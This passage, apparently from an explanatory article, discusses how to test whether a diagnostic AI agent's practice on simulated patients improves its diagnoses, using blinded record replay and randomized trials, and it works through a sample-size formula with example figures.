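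Running the same agent with and without the cases and rules it gathered from simulated patients would show how much they affect its diagnoses. Changgung could start with its existing records, if patients consent. Both versions of the agent would read what each past patient told the doctor and suggest a diagnosis. Doctors would then compare the suggestions with the final diagnosis, without knowing which version made which.

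A rough formula gives the smallest difference that such a test has an 80% chance of detecting:

$$d \approx 2.8\sqrt{\frac{q}{n}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of patients and $q$ is the share for whom one version is right and the other wrong. If $q$ is 15%, Wang Ye's 1,400 patients would be enough to detect a difference of about three percentage points. With 98 patients, as in the Boston trial, the difference would have to be about 11 points. DxEvolve's lessons from real records added five points in a second hospital, an effect that a trial as small as the one in Boston would probably miss.

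Replaying old records can't test how well an agent questions patients, because the human doctor has already chosen the questions. To test this, researchers would have to randomly assign new patients to the agent with simulated practice or the one without. If the agent without it got 56% of diagnoses right, as AMIE did with its first suggestion, they would need about 1,500 patients in each group to have the same chance of detecting a five-point gain. More than 40 doctors who each saw 100 patients a week, the rate that Li and colleagues assume, would see enough patients for both groups in less than a week.
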